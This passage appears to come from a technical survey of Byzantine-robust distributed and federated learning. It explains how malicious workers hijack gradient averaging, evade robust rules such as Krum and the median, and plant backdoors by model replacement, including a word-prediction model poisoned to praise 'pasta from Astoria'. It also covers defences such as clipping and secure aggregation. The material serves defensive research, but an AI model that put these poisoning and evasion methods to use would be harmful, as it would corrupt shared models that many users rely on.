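When the worker is blind, the resulting average differs from its target U by slightly less than the honest average, however large U is. In the earlier example, the four honest vectors add up to (4, 8). If the fifth worker aims for (−1, −2) and sends (−5, −10), the average is (−0.2, −0.4), which still points backwards but is only a fifth as long as intended. If it aims for (−100, −200) and sends (−500, −1,000), the average is (−99.2, −198.4), which is within 1% of the target.

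A Byzantine worker can keep the model from reaching the minimum without choosing a target. Suppose five workers train the one-parameter model with the loss (x − 3)², and the Byzantine worker sends the same nonzero number b in every round. The four honest gradients grow as the model moves away from 3, until their sum cancels b. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model settles at x = 3 − b/8. A worker that always sends −800 therefore takes the model to 103 from any starting point, without seeing any messages. If it doesn't know the loss function, it can't predict where the model will settle, but it still keeps the model away from the minimum.

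### Guessing the honest average

A worker can do better by estimating ḡ. If its estimate is ĝ and it sends nU − (n − 1)ĝ, the average becomes

U + ((n − 1)/n)(ḡ − ĝ).

The error does not depend on the target U, so the average misses a large target by the same amount as a small one. This holds only if the attacker knows n. If it assumes 110 workers when there are 100, the average overshoots U by 10%.

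The simplest estimate, ĝ, is one gradient that the worker computes from its own data. Suppose all workers draw examples from the same source, and each worker's gradient has variance s². Then ĝ has variance s² and ḡ has variance s²/(n − 1). The two are independent, so their difference has variance s² + s²/(n − 1) = s²n/(n − 1). Multiplying by ((n − 1)/n)² gives a mean squared miss of s²(n − 1)/n, just under the variance of one gradient.

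In the earlier example of noisy workers, the true gradient was 2 and each worker returned −1 or 5, so s² = 9. The table gives the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared miss) for one Byzantine worker among 100.

| What the worker uses for ĝ | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Zero (the blind attack) | 2.00 |
| One gradient of its own | 2.98 |
| The average of 100 gradients of its own | 0.42 |
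| The true honest average | 0 |

One gradient is a worse guess than zero here because its noise is larger than the true gradient. More data shrinks the miss, but not below about 0.30, because the worker cannot predict which examples the honest workers will draw. Honest training with 100 workers has the same typical error, so a Byzantine worker with plenty of data can steer the average about as accurately as an honest group can follow the gradient.

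If the workers' data differ, as they do on phones, a worker's own gradients may be a poor guide to everyone else's. An attacker that uses its own gradients to estimate the others' will then make some error that more of its own data cannot remove.

### Steering the model without seeing the other gradients

The blind attack is more accurate when the target is a position for the model rather than a value for the average. With the model at (0, 0), a learning rate of 0.1 and a target of (3, −1), the omniscient worker in the earlier example sent (−154, 42). A blind worker would send (−150, 50), which moves the model to (2.92, −1.16). This misses the target by less than one ordinary training step, and the worker can correct the error in the next round because the server sends it the new model.

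Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, turn this into a complete attack. Their "dictator client" wants the final model to reflect its own data and nobody else's. It sees no other client's data or updates, and needs only the learning rate, which it can estimate after one round. On the side, it trains a private model z on its own data alone. In each round it sends

(gradient of its own loss at z) + (x − z)/γ,

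where x is the server's current model and γ the learning rate. This is a simplified form of their formula. Their server adds the gradients up instead of averaging them, so the message needs no factor of n. The second term moves the server's model to z, and the first takes it one step further along the private path. All that remains of the other clients' work is their gradients from the current round, which the dictator removes in the next.

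Alipour and Amiri tested this on images of handwritten digits, with five clients that each held two of the ten digits. In ordinary training, the model's accuracy on the clients' data ranged from 66% to 96%. When the client with zeros and ones became a dictator, accuracy was 99.63% on its digits and 0.00% on all the others. A model trained only on zeros and ones never learns to output other digits, so the 0.00% shows only that the four honest clients had no lasting influence.

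The attack backfires if all the clients try it. Each one cancels what the group did in the previous round, so together they overcorrect and the loss grows. The analysis also assumes that every client takes part in every round, which is realistic for a few hospitals but not for millions of phones.

### Model replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack, called model replacement, that works when the server selects only a few phones per round and they return whole models. The server sends its current model G to the selected phones, subtracts G from each model they return, adds up the differences, divides the sum by a fixed number K, and adds the result to G. If K is the number of selected phones, the new model is the plain average of the returned models.

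An attacker that wants the next model to be X submits

G + K(X − G).

The attacker multiplies the difference between X and G by K, and the server divides by K, which returns the difference to its original size. The next model is X plus whatever the other phones contributed in that round. The attacker ignores their contribution, which is small once training has nearly converged because the phones' updates then mostly cancel out.

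For X, the researchers trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. One model classified images normally but labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. Another suggested the next word normally but completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The image task had 100 participants, with ten in each round. The word task used posts from 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 in each round. K was 100 in both tasks. The image model had 2.7 million parameters and the word model had 10 million, which was small even then.

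One attacker in one round was enough to raise accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. That accuracy then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Backdoors inserted early in training soon disappeared, because the honest updates were still large enough to overwrite them. Those inserted near convergence lasted much longer.

An attacker with several phones gets more chances to take part. On the word task, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the participants, about eight people, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Attackers who only corrupted their training data needed many more participants for a similar effect. The paper's introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000.

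The attacker doesn't need to know K. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor from round to round and checking whether the backdoor works. In their tests, factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not ruin the model's normal performance.

### Hiding from a robust rule

These attacks make up for missing knowledge by sending messages of large magnitude, which a plain average does not limit. A robust aggregation rule ignores or limits messages far from the rest, so an attacker has to keep its messages within the spread of the honest ones. To do this well, the attacker needs to know roughly where the honest messages lie and how widely they vary.

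In *A Little Is Enough*, the corrupted workers compute honest gradients on their own data and use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation for each parameter. They then all send the same vector, which differs from the mean by a modest multiple of the standard deviation in every entry. No single entry stands out, but over a million parameters the small shifts add up to a large error. Because the estimates are imprecise, the paper's tests shifted entries by at most 1.5 standard deviations, a little less than the calculated limit.

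In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a fifth of the workers were corrupt and shifted every entry of their messages by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% of its normal value with Krum, 52% with Bulyan (a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean) and 45% with a trimmed mean alone. It fell least with the plain average, by 28%, because averaging dilutes a small shift. If 24% of the workers shift their messages by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. The paper still does not recommend averaging, since the attacker could reserve one worker to send a huge vector in case the server uses a plain average.

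Later tests of this attack often give the attacker more knowledge than it originally had. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), the Byzantine workers know the honest updates and the aggregation rule, and choose whichever of six multiples does the most damage. A result against this version is weak evidence of how well an attacker could do with only its own data.

In Xie and colleagues' 2019 attack on the median and Krum, called inner-product manipulation, every Byzantine worker sends the average of the honest workers' gradients multiplied by a negative number, −ε. This is meant to make the inner product of the server's result and the true gradient negative, so that the model moves the wrong way.

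In one example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. In another, six honest workers send values between 0 and 0.5 that average about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the three identical values are close to each other and to the lowest honest values.

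In tests with 25 workers, an ε of 0.1 defeated the median with 12 Byzantine workers and Krum with 11. The same messages would not have reversed a plain average. If 13 honest workers each send g and 12 Byzantine workers each send −0.1g, the average is (13 − 1.2)g/25 = 0.47g, so training slows but continues in the right direction. With an ε of 10, the average would be about −4.3g, while Krum resisted attacks with a large ε.

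This attack assumes that the Byzantine workers know the honest average, and here that knowledge can matter. With 12 Byzantine workers among 25, the theorem for the median applies when every entry of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of one worker's gradient. If the attacker instead estimated the average from one gradient from each of its 12 workers, its typical error would also be 0.29 standard deviations. Assuming normally distributed noise, it would get the sign of an entry at that limit wrong about one time in six, and would then push the model in the right direction on that entry. It would make this mistake more often on smaller entries.

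An attacker needs to know less to defeat some robust rules than to defeat the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor attack easier. Honest phones' models are widely scattered around the current model G, and Krum selects a single model from the most crowded region. Every participant receives G, so the attacker can submit several backdoored models close to it to get one selected. The attacker doesn't need to scale them up, as it would against the average, because the server doesn't average them.

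### Recent attacks with partial knowledge

Later attacks use even less information. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) introduced PoisonedFL, which uses fake clients and needs no data or updates from genuine ones. It pushes the model in the same direction across rounds so that its effects don't cancel out.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) also remove communication between the attackers. They point out that an attacker controlling 20% of a million phones would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, and that the traffic could expose the attack. In their scenario, malware on each phone works alone and doesn't know the aggregation rule. It computes an honest update, then pushes it in the opposite direction. It uses the change in the server's model from one round to the next to estimate how far it can push the update without standing out.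 They argue that late in training, these changes are about as large as the differences between honest phones' models.

The table gives some of their results on handwritten digits with 20% malicious clients. Without an attack, each rule gave about 95% accuracy. The table includes Fang, an older attack tailored to particular robust rules.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Points lost, plain average | Points lost, median | Points lost, trimmed mean |
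|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | updates of all its clients, aggregation rule | 85.2 | 14.3 | 21.3 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | updates of all its clients | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| XFED | one device's data and the server's models | 81.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| PoisonedFL | nothing about genuine clients | 83.6 | 8.3 | 14.0 |

Against the plain average, attackers who knew more had no clear advantage. Three of the four attacks reduced the model almost to guessing, and the fourth failed because it stays too close to the honest mean. Fang, the best-informed attack, did the most damage to both robust rules, though it was only slightly more damaging than XFED against the median. Mouri and colleagues also tested FLTrust, a defence in which the server checks updates against a gradient from its own small, trusted data set. XFED lowered accuracy by only 7.4 points under FLTrust, but in federated learning the server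 isn't supposed to hold such data.

An attacker can also learn from the server's response. The malicious client in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) tests each new model to see how far the server has accepted its last contribution, then adapts. This lets it probe a defence without seeing any other client's update.

Designers of defences still commonly assume a better-informed attacker. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, and suggests the attacker might get the updates by eavesdropping on the clients' connections to the server.

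### Secure aggregation

Federated learning can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. This is meant to protect privacy, since an individual update can reveal details of the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed a version for phones.

A simple form of the idea uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three phones hold the values 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 10 for phones 1 and 2, −7 for phones 1 and 3, and 20 for phones 2 and 3, the phones send:

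- **Phone 1:** 3 + 10 − 7 = 6
- **Phone 2:** 5 − 10 + 20 = 15
- **Phone 3:** 4 + 7 − 20 = −9

The messages add up to 12, the same as the original values. In a real system, the secret numbers come from such a wide range that each message looks random.

Secure aggregation stops an eavesdropper from reading the honest updates, so a Byzantine phone can no longer calculate the exact message in Lemma 1, but it can still use the blind attack or an estimate. If phone 3 replaces its 4 with 292, the sum becomes 300, and the server cannot tell which phone is responsible.

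Secure aggregation hurts the server more than the attacker, because Krum, the median and most other robust rules have to compare individual messages, which the server can no longer see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that it makes their attack easier, since the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor trace it to a participant.

Several projects try to combine privacy with robustness. Giskard, the system without a server described earlier, computes an approximate median on encoded values. Touat and colleagues explain that such rules require heavy computation in encrypted form because they involve sorting and comparing. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other approaches. PEAR weights encrypted updates by similarity, and FedGT tests clients in groups to find malicious ones.

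*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) instead evaluates only the combined model, which secure aggregation leaves visible. Clients test the new model on their own data and report the loss. The server uses these reports to update the reputations of the previous round's clients, then selects the clients with the highest reputations for the next round. This preserves privacy, but the server reacts only after a bad update has entered the model, and it relies on loss reports that Byzantine clients can falsify.

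## What happened in experiments when averaging met hostile workers?

The March 2017 paper that introduced Krum proved that averaging fails against a Byzantine worker but included no experiments. The version published at NIPS that December included some. *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), a patent application that dates from November 2017, describes tests that match those the NIPS reviewers discuss.

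### The first tests of Krum

The researchers trained small neural networks on two standard data sets. Spambase contains 4,601 emails to sort into spam and ordinary mail, and MNIST contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Most tests used a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with two hidden layers. In the main spam test, 20 workers each computed a gradient from only three examples per round.

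The Byzantine workers attacked in one of two ways. In the noise attack, they drew every entry of their vectors from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200. In the omniscient attack, each calculated an accurate gradient from the whole data set, reversed it and multiplied it by a large number.

The team also tested Multi-Krum, which averages the m vectors with the best Krum scores. It is equivalent to Krum when m = 1 and to plain averaging when m = n. They set m to n − f, the number of honest workers.

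| Byzantine workers | Plain average | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | learns fastest | learns more slowly | about as fast as the average |
| 33%, sending noise | never improves | learns as if nobody attacked | best of the rules tested |
| 45%, omniscient | fails | matches an unattacked average once each worker uses 20 examples per round | comparable to an unattacked average |

The noise attack requires no knowledge of the model or the data, and it doesn't push the model in any particular direction. If six of 20 workers send noise, each entry of the average contains a random error with a standard deviation of 200 × √6/20, or about 24. The other 14 workers still contribute 70% of the true gradient, so the step points the right way on average. But the error is so much larger than the gradient that, at an ordinary learning rate, the model moves mostly at random instead of learning.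 The omniscient attack reverses the average, so the model takes large steps in the direction that increases the loss.

When nobody attacks, Krum is slower than averaging because it uses one worker's gradient and discards the other 19. With three examples per worker, each Krum update uses only three examples, compared with 60 for averaging. Larger mini-batches make the single gradient more accurate, which is why Krum caught up with averaging at 20 examples per worker.

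The 45% result may go beyond what Krum's proof guarantees. If those runs also had 20 workers, nine were Byzantine, and the proof covers at most eight.

### What the reviewers objected to

NIPS published the paper's three reviews. Reviewer 1 noticed that Krum slowed training even without Byzantine workers and seemed to end with a higher error than averaging, and asked whether that difference had a limit.

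Reviewer 2 liked the paper but thought the experiments did not suit its subject. Both data sets were small enough for one machine, so the tests were closer to a simulation than to training that needs many workers. The reviewer suggested training a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and asked why each worker used only three examples. The reviewer also wanted to see values of m other than n − f, since that choice assumes the server knows how many workers are Byzantine.

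Reviewer 2 also objected that the team measured the performance lost to robustness after only 500 rounds, which seemed to be an early phase of training. Krum uses one worker's mini-batch per round, so even with 100 examples per mini-batch, it would have used 50,000 examples by then, less than one pass through MNIST. An average over 20 workers would have used a million, or about 17 passes. The comparison at round 500 therefore shows how fast each rule learns, but gives little evidence of where Krum would have ended up.

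Reviewer 3 voted against acceptance. Krum did far worse than averaging when nobody attacked, and it seemed to do well only once a third of the workers were Byzantine, which the reviewer called "an extremely high failure rate". The reviewer expected averaging to remain very competitive at realistic rates. The authors apparently replied that distributed computing systems are commonly tested with 33% failures, since the reviewer accepted this in the final review but denied that it matters for machine learning, where accuracy comes first. The reviewer could not think of a case in which someone would need both many machines and protection against that many bad ones.

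Reviewer 3 also argued that a workstation with one graphics processor could already train on millions of examples. Deep networks, the reviewer said, needed many machines to divide up the neurons, while Krum only helps when the machines divide up the examples. Large training runs, such as the Nemotron-4 run described earlier, have since done both.

The test compared runs with no Byzantine workers to runs with 33%, so it could not show how few are enough to ruin an average. The argument about failure rates is therefore based on a misreading. By Lemma 1, one Byzantine worker is enough, and later experiments support this. *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) found that a single attacker sending noise or a negated model was already "devastating" for the mean. In the spam test, one noisy worker among 20 would have added an error with a standard deviation of 10 to every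 entry of the average.

The complaint about slower training was better founded, at least for Krum itself, but Multi-Krum largely removed the slowdown in the team's own tests. *Phocas* (2018) reported similar results from its trials, with six Byzantine workers among 20. Averaging failed under the same noise attack, while Krum and Multi-Krum converged only slightly more slowly than the best rule tested. Under an omniscient attack that multiplied the reversed gradients by 10²⁰, Multi-Krum again came close to the best rule, and Krum was slower.

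### AggregaThor

Two years later, some of the same researchers answered several of these objections with a working system. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) built robust aggregation into TensorFlow and trained a convolutional network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, much as Reviewer 2 had suggested. They used one machine as the server and 19 as workers.

A robust aggregation rule alone would not have protected TensorFlow. By default, any machine in a TensorFlow cluster could run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could overwrite the server's parameters directly instead of sending a false gradient. The team had to patch TensorFlow to prevent this.

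They first measured how much the robust rules slowed training when no Byzantine workers were present. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. The other times in the table are calculated from the slowdowns they report. Each worker used 250 examples per round, and the robust rules were set to tolerate four Byzantine workers.

| System | Slowdown | Time to the same accuracy | Share of running time spent on aggregation |
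|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, plain average | – | 3 min 9 s | – |
| AggregaThor, plain average | 7% | 3 min 22 s | – |
| AggregaThor, Multi-Krum | 19% | 3 min 45 s | 27% |
| AggregaThor, Bulyan | 43% | 4 min 30 s | 52% |

The second row separates the slowdown caused by the new software from the slowdown caused by the robust rules. Multi-Krum is only about 11% slower than AggregaThor's own averaging, and Bulyan is about 34% slower. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) reports an overhead of around 32% for ByzSGD, another robust system built on TensorFlow.

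Robust rules can slow training because they take longer to compute than an average and because they use fewer of the gradients, which makes each update noisier. Damaskinos and colleagues found that with 250 examples per worker, only the longer computation slowed training. Even the median of each entry, which uses a single worker's value, needed no more updates than the average. With 20 examples per worker, the median never reached the average's accuracy. Multi-Krum and Bulyan did, but they took longer than averaging.

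This largely answers Reviewer 3. It also answers the complaint about early results, since 1,000 updates at 250 examples per worker amount to 95 passes through the 50,000 training images. But CIFAR-10 is a small data set that one machine can handle, and the model was about a seventieth the size of the smallest GPT-2.

Computing a gradient takes longer for bigger models, so aggregation takes a smaller share of the total time. The team saw this with ResNet-50, a much larger image network, on which Multi-Krum and Bulyan stayed closer to the average's speed as the team added workers. However, I would be wary of applying the 19% to a modern data centre.

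AggregaThor's server receives each worker's full gradient, so it can compare them. In an all-reduce, no machine holds all the gradients, so a rule like Krum would need a different way of moving the data.

The same tests included Draco, which relies on replication. It computes each gradient nine times to tolerate four Byzantine workers, and it processed gradients at least ten times more slowly than the TensorFlow-based systems. Blanchard and colleagues had rejected replication for this reason in 2017.

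### How AggregaThor behaved under attack

The attacks in the AggregaThor experiments were mild. In one attack, only one of the 19 workers sent corrupted data. Ordinary TensorFlow diverged, while AggregaThor learned about as well as TensorFlow does with no Byzantine workers.

In another experiment, eight workers, none of them hostile, sent their gradients over UDP, a fast network protocol that does not resend lost packets. The team made the network drop 10% of packets, a rate they consider high for a data centre but realistic for long-distance connections. Plain averaging diverged when it used the damaged gradients. TensorFlow still learned over its usual protocol, which resends lost packets, but AggregaThor with UDP reached 30% accuracy more than six times as fast.

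Damaskinos and colleagues estimated how much computation an attack with carefully designed gradients would take, but did not run one. They argued that an attacker would have to solve an optimisation problem to get a harmful vector past Multi-Krum, which would take about 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 workers and a billion parameters. They concluded that Multi-Krum might be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server.

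That conclusion looks too optimistic. The attack in *A Little Is Enough*, from the same year, got past both Krum and Bulyan without such a calculation. AggregaThor offers Bulyan as the stronger protection of the two.

Even the proof for Multi-Krum is in some dispute. Damaskinos and colleagues say they proved it resilient in 2019 for any m up to n − f − 2, but in 2026 Bareilles and colleagues described their own proof as the first. The NIPS experiments used a slightly higher m, n − f. With six Byzantine workers among 20, that means averaging 14 vectors, while the 2019 proof covers at most 12.

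### Collapse, slower training and lost accuracy

Plain averaging fails when the false messages are very large. The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an undated page from an open-source project, reports results on MNIST under the noise attack from the Krum paper. Federated averaging ended at 9.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Krum reached 90.9%, Multi-Krum 93.8% and Bulyan 95.7%. Robust rules can also fail. ArKrum, a variant of Krum, fell to 9.6% under an attack aimed at Krum.

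Smaller false messages may only slow training. In the earlier example based on the attack by Xie and colleagues, the false messages roughly halve the average, so training takes about twice as many rounds at the same learning rate, but the model can still reach the same minimum.

In intermediate cases, the model finishes training but performs worse than it should. Small, consistent shifts hidden in the noise, like those in *A Little Is Enough*, cause this with both plain averaging and robust rules.

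El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had already warned in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that a proof of convergence does not rule this out. Training can settle at many flat places in a neural network's loss, and some give much better models than others. An attacker can steer training towards a bad one even under a robust rule, and has more room to do so when the model is large. If a false vector differs from an honest one by at most 1 in each of its d entries, the distance between them can be as large as √d, which is about 1,300 for AggregaThor's network.

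One remedy is to give the attacker less noise to hide in. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, each honest worker sends its momentum, a running average of its own gradients, instead of its latest gradient. In round t the momentum is

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ,

where gₜ is the new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9 and the noise is independent from round to round, the variance eventually falls to a nineteenth of a single gradient's, at the price of including some out-of-date gradients. The researchers tested this on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, under four attacks. Training worked best when they combined momentum with a robust rule. With only one of the two, it did poorly against some of the attacks.

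## Does limiting the size of each message rescue the average?

A lone Byzantine worker can control an average completely only if it can send vectors of any length. The obvious fix is for the server to shorten every vector longer than some limit C to length C before averaging, without changing its direction. Unlike clipping the finished average, this limits what each worker can add to the sum.

*FedGraM* (2025) describes limiting the size of each update as widely used in federated learning and easy to combine with cryptographic privacy tools. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) first considers a server that ignores any update above the limit. An attacker that knows the limit would stay within it, so the paper treats this defence as equivalent to clipping.

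### How clipping changes the average

The clipped average is

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = (clip(V₁) + … + clip(Vₙ))/n, where clip(V) = min(1, C/‖V‖) · V.

Lemma 1 shows that a single worker can fully control the result when messages are summed with fixed weights. It does not apply when each message is shortened to at most length C before averaging, because the weight of a message V then depends on its length. The weight is 1/n if ‖V‖ ≤ C and C/(n‖V‖) otherwise. Doubling a message that is already longer than C halves its weight, so its contribution stays the same. The rule is therefore non-linear, and its result is never longer than C.

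In the earlier five-worker example, the honest vectors average (1, 2) and none is longer than 2.35. The Byzantine worker turned the average into (−1, −2) by sending (−9, −18). With C = 2.4, the server shortens that message to about (−1.07, −2.15), and the average becomes about (0.59, 1.17). This points in the same direction as the honest average but is only a little over half as long. The server would shorten (−9,000, −18,000) to the same vector, so sending a larger message would not change the result.

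The general bound takes one line. Let h be the average of the honest messages, all within C, and let b be the average of the f Byzantine messages after clipping. Then F = ((n − f)h + fb)/n, so

F − h = (f/n)(b − h).

Neither b nor h is longer than C, so they are at most 2C apart, and the Byzantine workers can shift the result by at most 2fC/n. In the example this limit is 0.96, and the actual shift is 0.93.

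### What a steady push does

Byzantine workers can repeat this shift every round. Suppose every honest worker has the loss (μ/2)‖x‖², so that the optimum is x = 0 and each honest gradient is μx. The f Byzantine workers attack blind, all sending the same vector of length C in every round. If f is less than n/2, the model comes to rest where the honest gradients balance the push:

(n − f)μ‖x‖ = fC, so ‖x‖ = fC/((n − f)μ).

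With n = 10, f = 1, C = 1 and μ = 0.1, this distance is 1/(9 × 0.1), or about 1.1. The model ends up there from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough. The Byzantine worker chooses the direction, and it can hold the model at any point closer to the optimum by sending a shorter vector. Clipping has reduced the region it controls from the whole space to a ball around the optimum. The ball is larger when the loss is flatter, and with μ = 0.001 its radius is about 111.

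| Byzantine workers among 10 | Distance from the optimum | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10 or more | 5 or more |
| 6 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

With five Byzantine workers, the honest ones can offset the Byzantine messages only once their own gradients reach length C, at a distance of 10. With six, they never can, because the four honest messages add up to a length of at most 4, against 6 for the Byzantine ones. The model therefore drifts indefinitely, moving at least (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 times the learning rate in every round. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is a distance of at least 200 after 10,000 rounds.

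Clipping contributes to this failure because it also limits the honest workers' response. Without clipping, if the Byzantine workers sent vectors of length 1, the honest gradients would keep growing until the model stopped at a distance of 15.

### Choosing the limit

Lowering the limit C reduces the resting distance proportionally but can slow training. If the honest gradients are exact and nobody is Byzantine, this delay is the only drawback. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) explains that clipping an exact gradient shortens the step without changing its direction, and that gradients near a minimum are too short for the limit to affect them. With C = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers at most 0.001, so moving the model by 10 takes at least 10,000 rounds.

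Clipping also biases the average when gradients are noisy. In the earlier example, the true gradient was 2 and each worker returned −1 or 5 with equal probability. With C = 3, the possible values are −1 and 3, which average 1, half the true gradient. With C = 1, they are −1 and 1, which average zero, so the honest workers no longer move the model on average, even without an attack.

Koloskova and colleagues prove that training with a clipping limit of C can settle at a point where the true gradient still has length on the order of the smaller of σ and σ²/C, with σ² being the variance of the noise. Raising C reduces this bias, but no fixed C removes it for every problem.

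Setting the limit from the data may not help. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which half the gradients come from the loss ½x² and half from ½(x + r)², with r positive. The average loss has its minimum at −r/2. For positive x, the two gradients are x and x + r. Clipping at the median length, taken as the lower of the two, turns both into x. Training that starts at a positive x therefore stops at 0, where the true gradient is still r/2.

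If the noise never exceeds some length s, clipping can keep the average pointing downhill in expectation wherever the true gradient is long enough. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2026) proves that, under this noise limit, the expected clipped gradient points downhill whenever C is greater than s. This bound can be compared with the worst push that f Byzantine workers can make. If fewer than a third of the n workers are Byzantine, C = 2s gives the best guarantee, and the expected step points downhill wherever the true gradient is longer than 4fs/(n − f). For one Byzantine worker among ten, that threshold is 0.44s. The guarantee doesn't hold closer to the minimum, where the gradient is shorter than the threshold.

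In large models, the noise in an honest message can be much longer than the gradient. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true gradient has length 1. The noise in one message then has a typical length of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, so the server must set the limit C to about 10 to avoid shortening typical honest messages. If ten of 100 workers are Byzantine, the 90 honest ones contribute 0.9 in the direction of the gradient on average, because their noise points in different directions and mostly cancels. The Byzantine workers can all send messages of length 10 pointing directly against the gradient, which contribute 10 × 10/100 = 1 in the opposite direction. The average step then goes uphill, even though no Byzantine message is longer than a typical honest one.

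*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) describes the same trade-off for workers that exchange messages without a server. As the limit rises, one part of its error bound falls, while another part, due to the Byzantine workers, grows in proportion to the limit. The best limit balances the two, but calculating it requires knowing which workers are honest. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* uses the median length of all the updates received so far as a practical substitute.

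Some methods combine clipping with another defence. If the server samples only a few workers per round, Byzantine workers may occasionally form a majority of the sample, which defeats any robust rule. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) limits the damage in such rounds by tying the clipping level to how far the model has just moved, so the limit tightens as training converges.

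Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, tested clipping gradients to a fixed limit of 2 before applying a robust rule, with ten honest workers and three Byzantine ones. Clipping helped when the Byzantine workers reversed their gradients but failed completely when they used wrong labels. They also prove that any fixed limit C destroys the robust rule's guarantee. If all the honest vectors are identical, a robust rule must return that vector, but it cannot if the vector is longer than C, because clipping has shortened it.

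Their alternative sets a new limit each round. The server shortens the k longest messages to the length of the next longest, where k is 2f(n − f)/n rounded down. With one Byzantine worker among ten, k is 1. In the example of the steady push, the Byzantine message could never be longer than the longest honest one, so the push would fade as the model approached the optimum. In tests on CIFAR-10 with one Byzantine worker among 17 and very uneven data, this step raised the geometric median's accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 16% to 60%, compared with 70% for training without Byzantine workers. On handwritten digits, the benefit disappeared when training started from badly chosen parameters.

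### What the 2017 paper required of a replacement

Blanchard and colleagues did not require a replacement for the average to recover the honest average exactly. They defined a weaker property, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let G be a random vector distributed like an honest worker's estimate, let g be its expected value, the true gradient, and let α be a fixed angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. Whatever the f Byzantine workers send, the rule's output F must satisfy two conditions:

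- **(i)** ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0, where E F is the expected output and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product.
- **(ii)** For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the honest moments, E‖G‖ʳ¹ · E‖G‖ʳ² · …, whose exponents r1, r2, … add up to r.

The first condition concerns the direction of the output. For a short step, the loss falls by about the learning rate times the inner product of the output and the gradient, so a positive inner product means the model moves downhill on average. The condition holds if the expected output E F lies within ‖g‖ sin α of the gradient g, where the angle α sets the allowed error. With α = 30°, for example, the expected output may be wrong by up to half the gradient's length.

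The second condition limits the size of the rule's output, because a correct expected direction is not enough. Suppose a rule returned g plus or minus a vector a million times as long, with equal probability. Its expected value would be g, but every step would move the model far away. The second condition prevents this by tying the typical size of the output to that of honest gradients. Convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent traditionally assume limits on the moments of honest gradients, and this condition carries those limits over to the rule's output.

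The plain average violates the first condition in the five-worker example, where the inner product is −5. It also violates the second, because a Byzantine worker can send random vectors of any length.

The clipped average meets the first condition only where the gradient is long enough. If clipping leaves the honest messages alone, the worst Byzantine push gives

⟨E F, g⟩ = ((n − f)‖g‖² − fC‖g‖)/n,

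which is positive only if ‖g‖ is greater than fC/(n − f). For n = 10, f = 1 and C = 1, the boundary is 0.11, which is exactly the length of the honest gradients at the resting point 1.1 from the optimum.

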